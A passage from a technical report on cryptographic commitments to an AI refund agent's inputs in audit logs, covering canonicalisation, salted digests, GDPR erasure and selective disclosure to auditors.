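Another option is to hash the exact bytes without canonicalising them first. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) does this for the links of a hash chain. The log has one JSON record per line, and each record contains the SHA-256 digest of the previous line exactly as written, without the line break. A verifier must not reformat a line before hashing it.

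This lets a verifier check the chain without canonicalisation software, so two programs cannot disagree about the canonical form. The digest also covers fields that the verifier doesn't recognise, which Sahu leaves out of the signature. Sahu still needs a canonical form for that signature and defines its own. The outer fields come in a fixed order that isn't alphabetical, while the names inside the action-details field are sorted by Unicode code point, so a standard JCS library would not produce the right bytes.

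Hashing exact bytes requires someone to preserve them. Many databases parse JSON when they store it and write it out again when they return it, and if even one space changes, the digest no longer matches. The operator also has to define where the bytes begin and end. Mih and Sokolov consider "the payload bytes" too vague, and allow this kind of hashing only if the format's specification names the byte sequence, as the specifications for common signature formats do.

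Committing to the exact bytes of an agent's inputs has another advantage, which neither draft mentions. A language model takes text as input, so the two versions of the order record are different inputs even though JCS gives them the same canonical form. Field order or table layout might affect the model's answer. If the retailer commits only to the canonical form, an auditor trying to reproduce the refund decision cannot know which text to give the model.

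The retailer can get most of both benefits by placing the exact text inside a JSON string. JCS preserves every character of a string, including spaces and line breaks, so the digest commits to the exact text the model received and still fits Mih's formula. The retailer then has to keep that text. A separate canonical digest of the order record is useful if the customer or the warehouse holds a copy from another system. Exact text seems the better default for model inputs, while canonicalisation is better suited to the log entry, which passes through more systems.

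### When two digests can be compared

Merlini uses keccak256, whose digests look just like SHA-256 digests because both have 64 hexadecimal characters. Even if two parties both use SHA-256, they may have hashed different fields or used different canonical forms. Mih and Sokolov call the full set of these choices the digest context, and a verifier can compare two digests only if their contexts are compatible.

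Different digests may therefore come from the same document. Equal digests can also mislead an auditor. If a supplier's system leaves the warehouse's notes out of its digests, the records that say "opened" and "sealed" have equal digests, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the notes agree. Mih and Sokolov state the rule as "Bare hexadecimal equality alone is not a join", where a join is a link between two records.

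Their solution is a typed digest, which carries labels along with the value:

```
{
  "type":       "refund-policy",
  "purpose":    "agent-input",
  "digest_alg": "SHA-256",
  "digest":     "<64 hexadecimal characters>"
}
```

The type identifies the published specification that defines the context. The purpose is needed only when that specification defines several contexts for the type. The verifier obtains the document, recomputes its digest in that context and compares the result with the recorded digest. If the verifier cannot find the document or select exactly one context, it reports the reference as unresolved. This is different from a failed check, because an auditor who cannot obtain the refund policy, for example, cannot tell whether the retailer changed it.

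Labels can also go inside the hashed data, as the bytes 0x00 and 0x01 do in the refund tree. This is called domain separation. Farley adds the field's name to each leaf, so if the retailer hashed the memory note under the name "memory-note", it cannot later present the same text as the refund policy.

Programs must also write the digest in the same form. At a hackathon in Vienna in July 2026, a participant built a log entry from the 64 hexadecimal characters of a digest instead of the 32 bytes they represent, and the inclusion proof failed. The proof worked once the participant used the raw bytes. Farley puts the prefix "sha256:" before policy digests and chain links, and tells verifiers to reject a link with an unfamiliar prefix instead of guessing the algorithm from the link's length.

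Outsiders cannot recompute a digest if the operator keeps the method secret. Farley calls a policy digest with an unpublished construction "an opaque label, not a commitment". The retailer could show that two refunds carry the same label, but an outsider could not recompute the label from the policy. The outsider would have to trust the retailer's statement about which policy the label refers to, which a commitment is supposed to make unnecessary.

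Farley therefore specifies the construction in full. The software hashes the exact bytes of each policy file, lists the files' names and digests in a small JSON document, canonicalises that document and hashes it. It must not join the files first, because files containing "ab" and "c" would then give the same result as files containing "a" and "bc". The issuer can publish the files at a web address that contains the digest, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Earlier versions of Farley's software shortened the digest to 16 characters and used a method that varied with the policy engine. In the current draft, Farley tells verifiers to treat those older values as opaque labels.

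Sahu's draft recommends using a digest in place of sensitive content but doesn't specify how to compute it. Two programs that follow the draft could therefore produce valid receipts and still be unable to check each other's input digests.

### How well implementations agree

Mih and Sokolov report that seven parties took part in the tests at the IETF 126 hackathon in Vienna, and that four codebases produced identical bytes in specific contexts they shared. In one test, the company Glyphzero and Mih's reference software computed the same digest, beginning with 0b4da06b, for a record of delegated authority. In another, three codebases agreed on a digest beginning with 8cf0c36e for a record of a named person's approval. One project kept its own canonical form and took part only through a typed reference, so nobody claimed that its digests matched the others.

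The July report presented these results as evidence for jcs-n, which is JCS with an extra step that first removes every null, empty list and empty object. In September, Mih and Sokolov corrected the account. The Glyphzero record contained no such fields, so the extra step had nothing to remove, and the agreement supported only plain JCS. A survey of implementers found that only the maintainers of the reference software had built the extra step.

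Mih and Sokolov withdrew jcs-n on 18 August 2026, about three weeks after the July revision. Of the 203 existing records they compared, 191 had the same bytes with or without the extra step, and the other 12 came from early prototypes. The withdrawal removed a weakness for input commitments, because jcs-n would have deleted the empty result of a search for earlier complaints.

Plain JCS has broader support. *x402-canonicalisation-jcs* (2026) reports 192 byte-for-byte agreements among eight JCS programs, each written in a different language. Plain JCS is therefore ready for use, at least on the kinds of data tested.

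There is less evidence for the Capsule format. Mih lists implementations in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, but all four come from Mih's company, and only the Python version can create Capsules as well as check them. The four programs check what a verifier can recompute from the records themselves, but none performs the draft's second class of checks, in which a verifier obtains the private evidence behind an automatic check and recomputes its digest. Their agreement shows that they read the record in the same way, but does not test whether an auditor could recompute a digest from the retailer's stored inputs.

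Changes to the format have also made some old records fail verification. Revision 04 still let verifiers check Capsules made with jcs-n. Revision 05 removed that option and accepts only format 4, so a current verifier must reject an older Capsule even if nobody has altered it. Under Mih and Sokolov's own draft, a verifier may still accept a jcs-n digest if there is cryptographic proof, not just a date written in the record, that it existed before 18 August. Revision 06 of the Capsule draft tightened the rules for postponed decisions, and some collections of records that passed under revision 05 now fail.

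Early drafts are expected to change, but customers may dispute refunds years later. A retailer that adopts the format now should store the exact revision and a working copy of the verifier with its log. Otherwise, the software available later may be unable to check the digests, even if they are still mathematically sound.

### From eight inputs to one root

The retailer can now compute the commitment for the refund. This example combines Farley's leaf format with Mih's rule for numbers. The software first gives each input a name and a form:

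| Leaf | Name | What goes into the leaf | Digest (placeholder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | `1-system-prompt` | exact text | `13c8...` |
| L2 | `2-tool-definitions` | exact text, as sent to the model | `e240...` |
| L3 | `3-model-settings` | JSON object, with 0.7 written as "0.7" | `7b9f...` |
| L4 | `4-customer-message` | text after filtering | `c5d1...` |
| L5 | `5-order-record` | JSON object, with the price as "600.00" | `08ae...` |
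| L6 | `6-refund-policy` | exact text | `f763...` |
| L7 | `7-fraud-score` | the outside company's whole reply, as text | `2a94...` |
| L8 | `8-memory-note` | exact text | `91be...` |

Farley sorts leaves by name, and the numbers at the front keep them in the intended order. The order record is a JSON object here to show canonicalisation at work, though the retailer could store its exact text in the same way as the fraud score. The canonical leaf for the order record is a single line, broken here to fit the page:

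```
{"name":"5-order-record","salt":"<43 random characters>",
 "value":{"currency":"€","order":"71-20455","price":"600.00",
 "warehouse":{"box":"opened"}}}
```

The software then builds the tree described earlier, but with this canonical line in place of the joined salt and record:

```
L5    = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ canonical leaf 5)
root  = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ H1234 ‖ H5678)  =  9c41...e07b  (placeholder)
```

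Building the full tree takes 15 hash operations, eight for the leaves and seven for the nodes above them. The root becomes the log entry's `input_root`.

A simpler design would join all the inputs into the finished prompt and hash that once. It takes less code and covers details that the tree misses, such as the order of the inputs and any headings the software put between them. But as with a digest of the finished request, nobody can check the warehouse's note without the whole text, and a mismatch does not show which input differs.

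A digest of joined text also doesn't show where one input ends and the next begins. Suppose the refund policy ends with "deduct 20 percent for opened goods" and the memory note reads "or if in doubt". If the software joins the two without a marker, the retailer could later claim that all of it was policy, and the digest would still match. In the tree, the two texts are in separate leaves with their own names, so the digest would not match that claim.

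In an intermediate design, modelled on Farley's method for policy files, the retailer lists the eight leaf digests in a JSON object and hashes the object's canonical form. The result fits Mih's `agent_input_digest`, but a Merkle root does not, because it is a hash of 0x01 and two digests instead of a JSON value.

| | One digest of the prompt | Digest of a list | Root of a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
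| What an auditor needs to check the order record | the whole prompt | the record, its salt and seven digests (224 bytes) | the record, its salt and three digests (96 bytes) |
| Fixes the boundaries between inputs | only with clear markers | yes | yes |
| Covers the order and headings in the prompt | yes | no | no |
| Fits Mih's formula | yes, as a JSON string | yes | no |

With eight inputs, the tree saves only 128 bytes per check over the list, so a retailer that uses Capsules could reasonably choose the list. The tree is better when an agent reads hundreds of passages, because with 1,024 inputs a check needs ten digests using the tree and 1,023 using the list.

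Either design can also cover what the single digest covers. The retailer could add the finished prompt as a ninth leaf. Under Farley's rule for uneven trees, the first eight leaves keep their existing tree, and one more hash combines that tree's root with the new leaf. The proof for the order record grows from 96 to 128 bytes.

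## When does a digest expose the data behind it, and can that data be erased?

A bare digest hides an input only if there are too many plausible inputs for anyone to hash and compare. Several of the refund agent's inputs have few enough plausible values that someone could identify them this way.

### Guessing an input

Suppose the retailer logs a bare digest of the finished prompt. The prompt is a 10,000-character template, and a former employee has a copy. Only the price of the returned item is unknown, and the retailer sells nothing above 1,000 euros. In cents, that leaves 100,000 possible prices, so the former employee runs this loop:

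```
for cents = 1 to 100000:
    guess = template with the price cents / 100
    if SHA-256(guess) equals the logged digest:
        print the price and stop
```

The loop hashes at most 100,000 × 10,000 bytes, or one gigabyte, which takes a laptop about a second.

If the unknown part is a nine-digit identity number, there are a billion candidates and ten terabytes to hash, which would take the same laptop about three hours. Because SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, the attacker can hash the unchanging start of the prompt once and reuse the intermediate result, which saves most of the work if the number comes near the end. If the retailer hashes the identity number as a separate leaf, each guess is only a few dozen bytes long. A processor core that tries ten million guesses a second then finishes in under two minutes, and a graphics card takes less than a second.

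Splitting the inputs into leaves makes them easier to guess as well as easier to open. The order record is the easiest to guess. The log entry already shows the order number and the payment of 480 euros, so anyone who knows the record's layout and the machine's price only has to guess the warehouse's note. If the note can only read "opened" or "sealed", two guesses are enough.

An inclusion proof can also give an attacker a digest to test guesses against. Suppose the retailer opens the memory note, leaf 8, for the customer. The proof must include the sibling digest L7, which covers the fraud company's reply. If the reply has a fixed form with a score from 0 to 100, and the leaf has no salt, the customer can find their own fraud score by hashing at most 101 possible replies, even though the retailer didn't mean to disclose it.

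Long free text is safer because nobody can list every message a customer might write. But an attacker who already has a candidate, such as an email from a hacked mailbox, can hash it and confirm that the agent read exactly that text.

Mih and Sokolov recommend a salt or a selective-disclosure scheme for any value from a short list, a narrow range of numbers or a set of short identifiers. *Mandato* counts its hash commitments as a data-minimisation measure under European privacy law but doesn't specify a salt. The advice also applies there, because typical arguments to an agent's tools include amounts and account numbers, which are easy to guess.

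### Salts and keys

The strongest common remedy is a fresh, secret, random salt for every input. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An attacker who knows that the note says either "opened" or "sealed" would still have to try every salt to test either word, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion attempts a second. Farley requires a separate salt of at least 16 bytes (128 bits) for each committed field and recommends 32 bytes. In the selective-disclosure draft, Mih uses a 16-byte salt for each hidden field.

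The salt has to stay secret. Websites often store salts next to their users' password hashes, where the salts only prevent an attacker from cracking many passwords at once. In an agent's log, a salt stored next to the commitment would again let an attacker guess the note in two attempts. The retailer therefore has to keep the salts outside the log and protect them as carefully as the inputs. The salts for eight inputs take up at least 128 bytes per refund.

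A keyed hash avoids storing a salt for each input. The standard construction, HMAC, combines the input with a secret key, and nobody without the key can test a guess:

com = HMAC(key, input)

A keyed digest is always the same for the same input and key, so an outsider can tell that two refunds used the same memory note and probably belong to the same customer. An auditor needs the key to check a revealed input against its digest, and can then test guesses against every other digest made with that key.

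Using one salt for a whole tenant has both weaknesses. A tenant is an organisation that shares a software service with others, as the retailer would if it rented its agent from a platform. Mih recommends a per-tenant salt or a private manifest for the Capsule's digests of the private reason for a decision and of the evidence behind an automatic check. A per-tenant salt keeps outsiders from guessing, but once the retailer reveals it to one customer to open one order record, that customer can start guessing other customers' records.

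| Method | Can an outsider test guesses? | Do equal inputs give equal values? | What does opening one input expose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare digest | yes | yes | nothing new, since guessing was already possible |
| One key or salt per tenant | only if it leaks | yes | every other input under the same key or salt, to guessing |
| Fresh salt per input | only if that salt leaks | no | only that input |

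An operator can combine the convenience of a key with the safety of separate salts by deriving each salt from a master secret:

salt = HMAC(customer's secret, "48213/5-order-record")

The label contains the log entry's number and the input's name, so every input gets its own salt. An auditor who receives one salt cannot calculate the others, and the retailer has to store only one secret per customer. Farley allows derived salts but recommends fresh random ones as the default. A leaked master secret exposes all of that customer's inputs to guessing.

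Hiding which inputs are equal also makes auditing harder. If each refund has a freshly salted commitment to the refund policy, an auditor cannot tell that 5,000 refunds used the same policy without opening all 5,000 leaves. The policy is public, so there is little reason to hide it, and a bare digest in each entry would let the auditor group the refunds by policy immediately. The choice is harder for the system prompt, since a bare digest would show outsiders each time the retailer changed it.

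Not every digest in the Capsule draft can be salted. Mih's `request_digest`, for example, has no salt and must stay visible. A payment request may contain little more than an amount, a currency and an order number, all of which can be guessed. Many payment systems add a random reference to each request so that repeating it doesn't trigger a second payment, and that reference works as a salt as long as it stays secret. A retailer whose provider doesn't use one lacks this protection. For digests that operators may salt, Mih and Sokolov require the format to declare the salt as part of the digest context.

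Salting a digest doesn't protect the input if the log also contains it. Farley defines an optional field, `payload_digest`, for data too large to put in a receipt, such as a tool's input or output. It holds a SHA-256 digest, the size in bytes and, optionally, a plaintext preview of the first 256 characters. The customer's unfiltered message, including the card number, is 72 characters long, so the preview would show all of it. For a tool's input, the preview would also break Farley's ban on tool arguments in receipts. Operators should leave the preview out. The size also helps an attacker, because it rules out guesses of the wrong length.

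### What should never enter the log

A salt can leak years later, and by then the commitment may be in logs that the retailer does not control. Mih therefore requires developers to sort every field into one of three tiers before it enters a Capsule.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Example from the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | labels and reference numbers that identify no person and carry no content | the agent's name |
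| Digest only | content that somebody may need to check later | the order record |
| Never enters | user and session identifiers, account handles, passwords, keys and access tokens | the customer number |

Only fields on a permitted list should be included. Mih prefers this to a list of forbidden fields because a software update may add a field that nobody has thought to forbid.

Mih bars user identifiers, even as digests, because "hashing is not anonymization for low-entropy identifiers", which are identifiers with few possible values. If an operator must link one person's records, Mih recommends an encrypted identifier or a pairwise one, which differs for each party that receives it.

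This reasoning is convincing for bare digests of short numbers, but weaker for a customer number hashed with a fresh, unguessable salt or for a session identifier that is a long random value. The stronger argument for a complete ban is that an operator cannot withdraw a Capsule from an append-only log if the salt leaks.

A complete ban would be hard to reconcile with input commitments. The model reads customers' messages, which include names and account numbers. If the retailer removes these before hashing but not before calling the model, the commitment no longer covers what the model read. It seems more sensible to apply the ban only to fields that consist of an identifier, and to treat a message that contains one as content, hashed with its own salt. Mih should state which reading is correct.

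The example log entry also needs a change because it contains the order number in plaintext, and anyone with access to the retailer's order database can use that number to find the customer. A random reference, with the link to the order stored elsewhere, would fit Mih's first tier better.

### When a digest is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Four of the refund's eight inputs are clearly personal data: the customer's message, the order record, the fraud score and the memory note. The system prompt, tool definitions, model settings and policy normally are not.

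The status of a commitment to the order record is less obvious. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of Europe's data protection authorities, addresses a closely related case in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, final since 7 July 2026. The guidelines cover hashes of personal data in records that are hard to change. The EDPB considers a salted or keyed hash personal data even if a company stores only the hash on the blockchain and keeps the data and the salt elsewhere. It generally considers unsalted, unkeyed hashes insufficient to protect confidentiality on a public blockchain.

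The EDPB's blockchain guidelines apply to agent logs mostly by analogy. The EDPB defines blockchains as distributed databases without central management, but the retailer's log has one manager. The EDPB also leaves blockchains run by and for a single entity partly outside the guidelines' scope, though it suggests that the same protective measures could be useful there. The analogy is closest for a root that the retailer sends to a transparency service, because the retailer cannot take it back.

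Whether that root is personal data for the service is a separate question, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) issued a ruling that bears on it on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors, according to the CJEU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). The SRB collected their comments and replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. It then passed the comments to a third party. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told people about this.

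The EU Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal for one party and not for another, depending on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*). Chiara (2025), in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, calls this a relative approach. The court was interpreting a regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in identical terms (Baker Botts, *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*), so the ruling matters for private companies too.

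The ruling suggests that the same 32 bytes in the refund example can be personal data for one party but not for another. The retailer holds the order record and the salt, so the commitment is personal data for the retailer, which agrees with the EDPB's view. A transparency service that receives only a salted root, and has no realistic way to get the salts or the inputs, could argue that it holds no personal data. That argument fails for a bare digest of the order record if the service can find the customer's record with a few guesses. Whether a guessing attack is practical may therefore determine whether the digest is legally personal data, as well as whether it exposes the record. The service's position also depends on what else it receives. Mih's registration statement must include a subject label, and a customer's name there would identify the customer despite the salts.

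The ruling also limits what the retailer gains. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the court judged an organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data from that organisation's own position when it collects the data. The retailer should therefore tell customers about an outside recipient of their commitments, even if that recipient could never identify the customers. Clifford Chance also reports that the court considered the comments to relate to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. A customer's complaint to a refund agent probably relates to the customer for the same reason, even after a filter has removed the name.

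### Erasing an input

The GDPR requires organisations to erase personal data once they no longer need it and any legal retention period has ended. In a hash chain, the retailer cannot simply delete the log entry for the refund, because every later entry depends on it. In its guidelines, the EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and warns that complying "may require deleting the whole blockchain" if the designers didn't plan for deletion.

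Salted commitments are a way to plan for it. Assume that the retailer added the finished prompt as a ninth leaf. To erase the order record, it would:

1. delete its stored copies of the record, including those in backups and in the finished prompt;
2. destroy the salts of leaf 5 and leaf 9;
3. keep the two leaf digests, so that the remaining leaves still lead to the root.

The chain and its signatures still verify. The retailer can also still open the refund policy, because its proof needs the digest L5 but not the order record itself. If the retailer had used one digest of the whole prompt instead of a tree or list, erasing the order record would also have made the other inputs impossible to check.

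To erase the data, the retailer has to delete both the record and the salt. If it deletes only the record, anyone who finds the salt can test "opened" and "sealed" against the digest again. Deleting only the salt leaves the record in place, although nobody can match it to the commitment any more. If the retailer never used a salt, the digest remains open to guessing even after the record is deleted, so the retailer has to decide whether to use salts before it writes the first entry.

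Farley's option of one master secret per person makes erasure easier. A customer with 40 refunds might have 200 leaves containing personal data, five in each entry. If the retailer has kept no copies of the derived salts, it can make all 200 commitments impossible to open by destroying one secret. It still has to delete the inputs. Farley requires that destroying one person's secret not affect commitments about anyone else, so a memory note about two customers would need its own salt. The retailer has no technical means of recalling openings it has already given to an auditor or a customer.

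The EDPB accepts deleting the salt or key, with conditions. It says the hash should then no longer be linkable to the original data, provided that nobody has broken the algorithm, the secret never leaked and the salt was well chosen. It is more confident about "perfectly hiding" commitments. Once the original data and the secret value needed to open such a commitment are deleted, it considers the commitment useless, because nobody can recover or recognise the data from it.

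Perfectly hiding is a technical term, and salted SHA-256 doesn't meet it. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every salt with "opened" and every salt with "sealed", and would almost certainly find a match for only one of them if the salt has 128 bits. A Pedersen commitment does meet the definition:

com = g^m · h^r mod p

Here p is a large prime, and g and h are public numbers whose powers repeat after q steps, where q is also prime. The message m is the digest of the input treated as a number below q, and r is a secret random number below q. For every other message m′, exactly one r′ gives the same com, so com alone reveals nothing about the input, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power.

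The same property weakens the commitment as evidence. Suppose the retailer knew the number x for which h = g^x. Then com = g^(m + xr), and the retailer could open it to any message m′ by choosing

r′ = r + (m − m′)/x mod q

An operator that knew x could show the customer a note reading "opened" when the agent had read "sealed". Today nobody can feasibly compute x if the designers choose g, h and p properly, but a large quantum computer could. No scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, because if every message fits the commitment, someone with enough computing power can always find a second opening. An audit log exists mainly to bind its operator, so salted SHA-256 seems the better choice, even though it falls under the EDPB's more cautious paragraph.

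Encrypting inputs in the log and later destroying the key is a weaker way to erase them. An operator could do this with *Agent Flight Recorder*, which encrypts its entries. But the log would still contain the whole input in encrypted form, and the EDPB warns that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually fail if a blockchain lasts indefinitely. A 32-byte commitment is too short to contain a 10,000-character prompt, so a future attacker would still have to guess the prompt.

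European regulators have not yet settled when the data left after a deletion count as anonymous. Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) reported in August that the EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation were a draft under public consultation. Even in its final blockchain guidelines, the EDPB says only that deleting the off-chain data "may" prevent identification, depending on the method and the facts. Destroying a salt also does not make a log entry anonymous if the entry still contains the order number in the clear and the retailer keeps the order in its accounts.

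### What the auditor loses

Once the data is erased, an auditor can no longer use the commitment to check what the agent read. The EDPB says the remaining blockchain entry loses all its meaning but still lets people verify the other entries. If the retailer erases the order record after six months and the customer sues in the seventh, the log shows that the agent read something about the order, but nobody can establish whether the note said "opened".

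The retailer also chooses when to delete, and might want to delete a record that shows its agent ignored the note. The GDPR lets an organisation keep data that it needs for legal claims, so the retailer can and should suspend deletion once a customer disputes a refund. The retailer could also give the customer the order record, its salt and the inclusion proof at the time of payment. The customer would then still have evidence after the retailer deletes its copy, and the retailer would not have to keep the record only for the customer's benefit.

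Laws on log retention, covered in a later section, may set a minimum period. Within those limits, the retailer can set different periods for different leaves. It could keep the openings of the system prompt, tool definitions, settings and policy for many years, if they contain no personal data, and erase the rest when the dispute period ends. An auditor could then still check which policy applied to an old refund, but not what the agent had read about the customer.

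### Recording a deletion

When an auditor asks for the order record and the retailer cannot open it, the retailer may have erased it lawfully, lost it by accident or hidden it. The log should help the auditor tell these cases apart, but the Capsule drafts do little to make this possible. In the selective-disclosure draft, Mih lets operators add decoys, random values that look like commitments and hide how many fields there are. A verifier has to treat every unopened value as a decoy and, in most cases, silently ignore it. An erased field therefore looks the same as one that was withheld or never existed. Mih also requires operators to keep salts for as long as anybody may need a disclosure, but gives no procedure for when that period ends.

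The main Capsule draft has a section on retention declarations. When one record cites another document, Mih lets the operator attach a promise about how long that document will be available. The promise has three fields:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `declarant` | who makes the promise (always required) |
| `retained_until` | the document will remain available at least until this date |
| `not_retained_after` | nobody will keep the document beyond this date |

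The declaration must include at least one date. For the order record, the retailer could promise to keep it available until 3 May 2027 and delete it by 3 June 2027. If the retailer could not produce the record in February, the customer could point to the broken promise, but by July the declaration would make lawful deletion the likelier explanation.

But a declaration states only what somebody intends. Mih calls it "declared, not attested" and forbids verifiers to report it as verified. There is no field to confirm that the deletion took place. The declaration also belongs to a citation, so the retailer cannot attach it to a bare `agent_input_digest` and would have to cite each input separately. Nobody can edit a finished record, so a retailer that keeps the order record longer because of a dispute has to explain that in a new record. A verifier must not hold a missing declaration against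 the operator.

Mih and Sokolov mention erasure tombstones, which are records that mark a deletion, but leave other specifications to define them. A simple one for the refund could look like this:

```
{
  "entry":         61877,
  "time":          "2027-06-01T02:00:00Z",
  "action":        "erase_openings",
  "target_entry":  48213,
  "leaves":        [4, 5, 7, 8, 9],
  "reason":        "retention period ended",
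  "rule":          "deletion schedule 2.1"
}
```

The entry names leaf positions without repeating any personal data, and it joins the hash chain like any other action. It cannot prove that the retailer destroyed every copy, because nobody can prove they don't have a file. But with a receipt from a transparency service, it would show when the retailer claimed to have erased the openings. An auditor could compare that date with the deletion schedule and the date of the customer's complaint. The auditor would have little reason to suspect a scheduled deletion of the order record before the complaint, but an unscheduled deletion the day after it would need an explanation.

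## How can some inputs be shown to an auditor or counterparty and the rest withheld?

A single digest of the finished prompt can be checked only against the whole prompt, so to let the customer check the warehouse's note, the retailer would also have to show the system prompt and the fraud score. Hashing the inputs separately in December would not help, because those digests would prove only what the retailer held in December. The retailer therefore has to record a separate salted digest for each input that it may later want to show alone when it first writes the log entry.

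### Salted lists

The best-established method comes from digital identity documents. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines a format called SD-JWT, which the IETF has approved as a proposed standard, RFC 9901. An issuer, such as a government office, signs a document containing salted digests of a citizen's details, and the details themselves are sent separately. The citizen can then show the address to one verifier and the birth date to another. The signature remains valid when a value is withheld because it covers only the digests.

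In the companion to the Capsule draft, Mih applies this method to the fields of a Capsule. To hide the field `operator`, the retailer's software would:

1. generate a random 16-byte salt and write it as 22 characters of text;
2. build the array `["<salt>", "operator", "example-retailer"]`;
3. put the array in canonical form (JCS), hash it with SHA-256, and write the digest as 43 characters;
4. delete `operator` from the record and add the digest to a list named `_sd`;
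5. add at least one random decoy digest (a SHOULD);
6. sort the list, so that a digest's position does not show which field it replaced;
7. compute the Capsule's identifier over the result, so that the identifier stays the same whichever fields the retailer reveals later.

The record then contains:

```
"_sd_alg": "sha-256",
"_sd": ["<decoy>", "<digest of the operator array>"]
```

To reveal the field, the retailer sends the array from step 2. The verifier recomputes its digest and looks for it in the `_sd` list of the relevant part of the record. It reports an error if the digest is missing, if another disclosure has already used it, or if the array names a field that must stay visible. Otherwise it puts the field back, ignores the remaining digests, and runs the usual Capsule checks on the rebuilt record.

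Mih fixes which fields an operator may hide:

| Part of the record | May be hidden | Must stay visible |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | operator; agent's name and version | record and action identifiers; action type; time |
| Decision | reason class; reference to the authority; digest of the private reason | the decision; the type of approver; whether a human decided |
| Effect | type; external reference; how reversible it is; who vouches for it | status; digests of the request and response |
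| Other | single automatic checks; compliance tags | assurance claims; links to other records |

Most of the visible fields are ones a verifier needs for its checks. If the retailer could hide the response digest, for example, nobody could check that a payment marked as confirmed had received a response. Fett and colleagues similarly forbid hiding anything critical to an identity document's validity, such as its expiry date.

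The `operator` field can be hidden, but every Capsule requires it, and a verifier who does not receive a required field must report that verification failed. Software following this rule would therefore reject the record in the case Mih uses to motivate the draft, where somebody must be shown that a gate blocked an action without learning which operator was involved.

The companion is also out of date. Mih wrote it in June 2026 for revision 01 of the Capsule draft and format 2, but Mih's revision 06 accepts only format 4. Revision 06 also includes links to other records in the Capsule's identifier, which the companion leaves out. It still refers implementers to the companion for selective disclosure, so they cannot follow both documents exactly as written.

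A more basic limit for input commitments is that the companion hides fields of the record, which does not contain the agent's inputs. The retailer can apply the same construction to the inputs by hashing one salted array for each of the eight and committing to the list of digests in `agent_input_digest`, as in the list design described earlier. To open the order record, it would send the list and the array for that input.

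Programmers cannot use an ordinary SD-JWT library for Mih's scheme, because the same salt, name and value give different digests. SD-JWT, as specified by Fett and colleagues, hashes the encoded text of the array exactly as the issuer wrote it, including spaces, while Mih's scheme hashes the canonical form. The SD-JWT rule seems safer for long-lived records because the verifier receives the exact string that the issuer hashed, so a faulty canonicalisation program cannot cause a mismatch.

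*SPICE SD-CWT* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2025) adapts SD-JWT to tokens in CBOR, a compact binary counterpart of JSON that SCITT also uses for its signed statements. SD-CWT computes the digest in a third way, so a log format has to name which of the three it uses. An operator whose records are already in CBOR would have reason to choose SD-CWT, but a Capsule is JSON.

### Merkle openings

Farley's draft uses a Merkle tree instead of a list. In its commitment mode, the receipt's optional Merkle root goes in the `committed_fields_root` field, which the signature covers. Verifiers that do not support this mode can still check the signature without interpreting the field.

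To open one field, the issuer sends the same things as in the refund tree, plus the number of leaves. The verifier has to work out from the position and the number of leaves whether each sibling goes on the left or the right, because the proof doesn't include this. Farley warns that programs commonly pad the tree until its size is a power of two, which gives the wrong path for other sizes. If the retailer adds the finished prompt as a ninth leaf, that leaf has a single sibling, the root of the other eight. A program that pads the tree to 16 leaves would require four siblings and reject a correct proof.

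The refund's eight inputs take up the following space, counting only digests and leaving out salts and values:

| | In the log entry | Sent with one opened input | Sent when all eight are opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted list in the entry | 256 bytes | 0 | 0 |
| Root of a Merkle tree | 32 bytes | 96 bytes | 0 |

The list takes 224 more bytes per entry and saves 96 bytes per opening, so it saves space only if the retailer expects to open at least three inputs separately for the average refund. Most refunds never lead to a dispute, so the tree usually takes less space. For a million refunds, the roots would take up 32 megabytes and the lists 256 megabytes. Neither is a serious burden. Farley recommends SD-JWT, an approved standard, to anyone who needs selective disclosure for JSON Web Tokens and doesn't need a tree.

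### Three audiences for one refund

Suppose three outsiders ask about the 480 euro refund. A consumer regulator wants to know whether the agent applied the published deduction, the customer wants to know why 120 euros are missing, and the fraud-score company wants to know whether the retailer used the score it supplied.

The regulator needs the price and the condition of the box but not the customer's identity. The order record contains both, together with the order number. The retailer can divide the record further using what Fett and colleagues call recursive disclosure, in which a hidden value contains the digests of smaller hidden values. Leaf 5 would then contain four salted digests, for the order number, the price, the currency and the warehouse's note. The retailer opens the leaf and reveals every value except the order number. The regulator reads a price of 600 euros, a note of "opened"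 and a policy of 20 percent, and can confirm that 600 × 0.8 = 480.

| | Regulator | Customer | Fraud-score company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | system prompt, tool definitions, model settings, policy, three fields of the order record | own message, order record, policy, memory note | fraud score |
| Withheld | customer's message, order number, fraud score, memory note | system prompt, tool definitions, model settings, fraud score | the other seven inputs |
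| Digests needed to reach the root | L4, H78 | L3, H12, L7 | L8, H56, H1234 |
| Size of those digests | 64 bytes | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |

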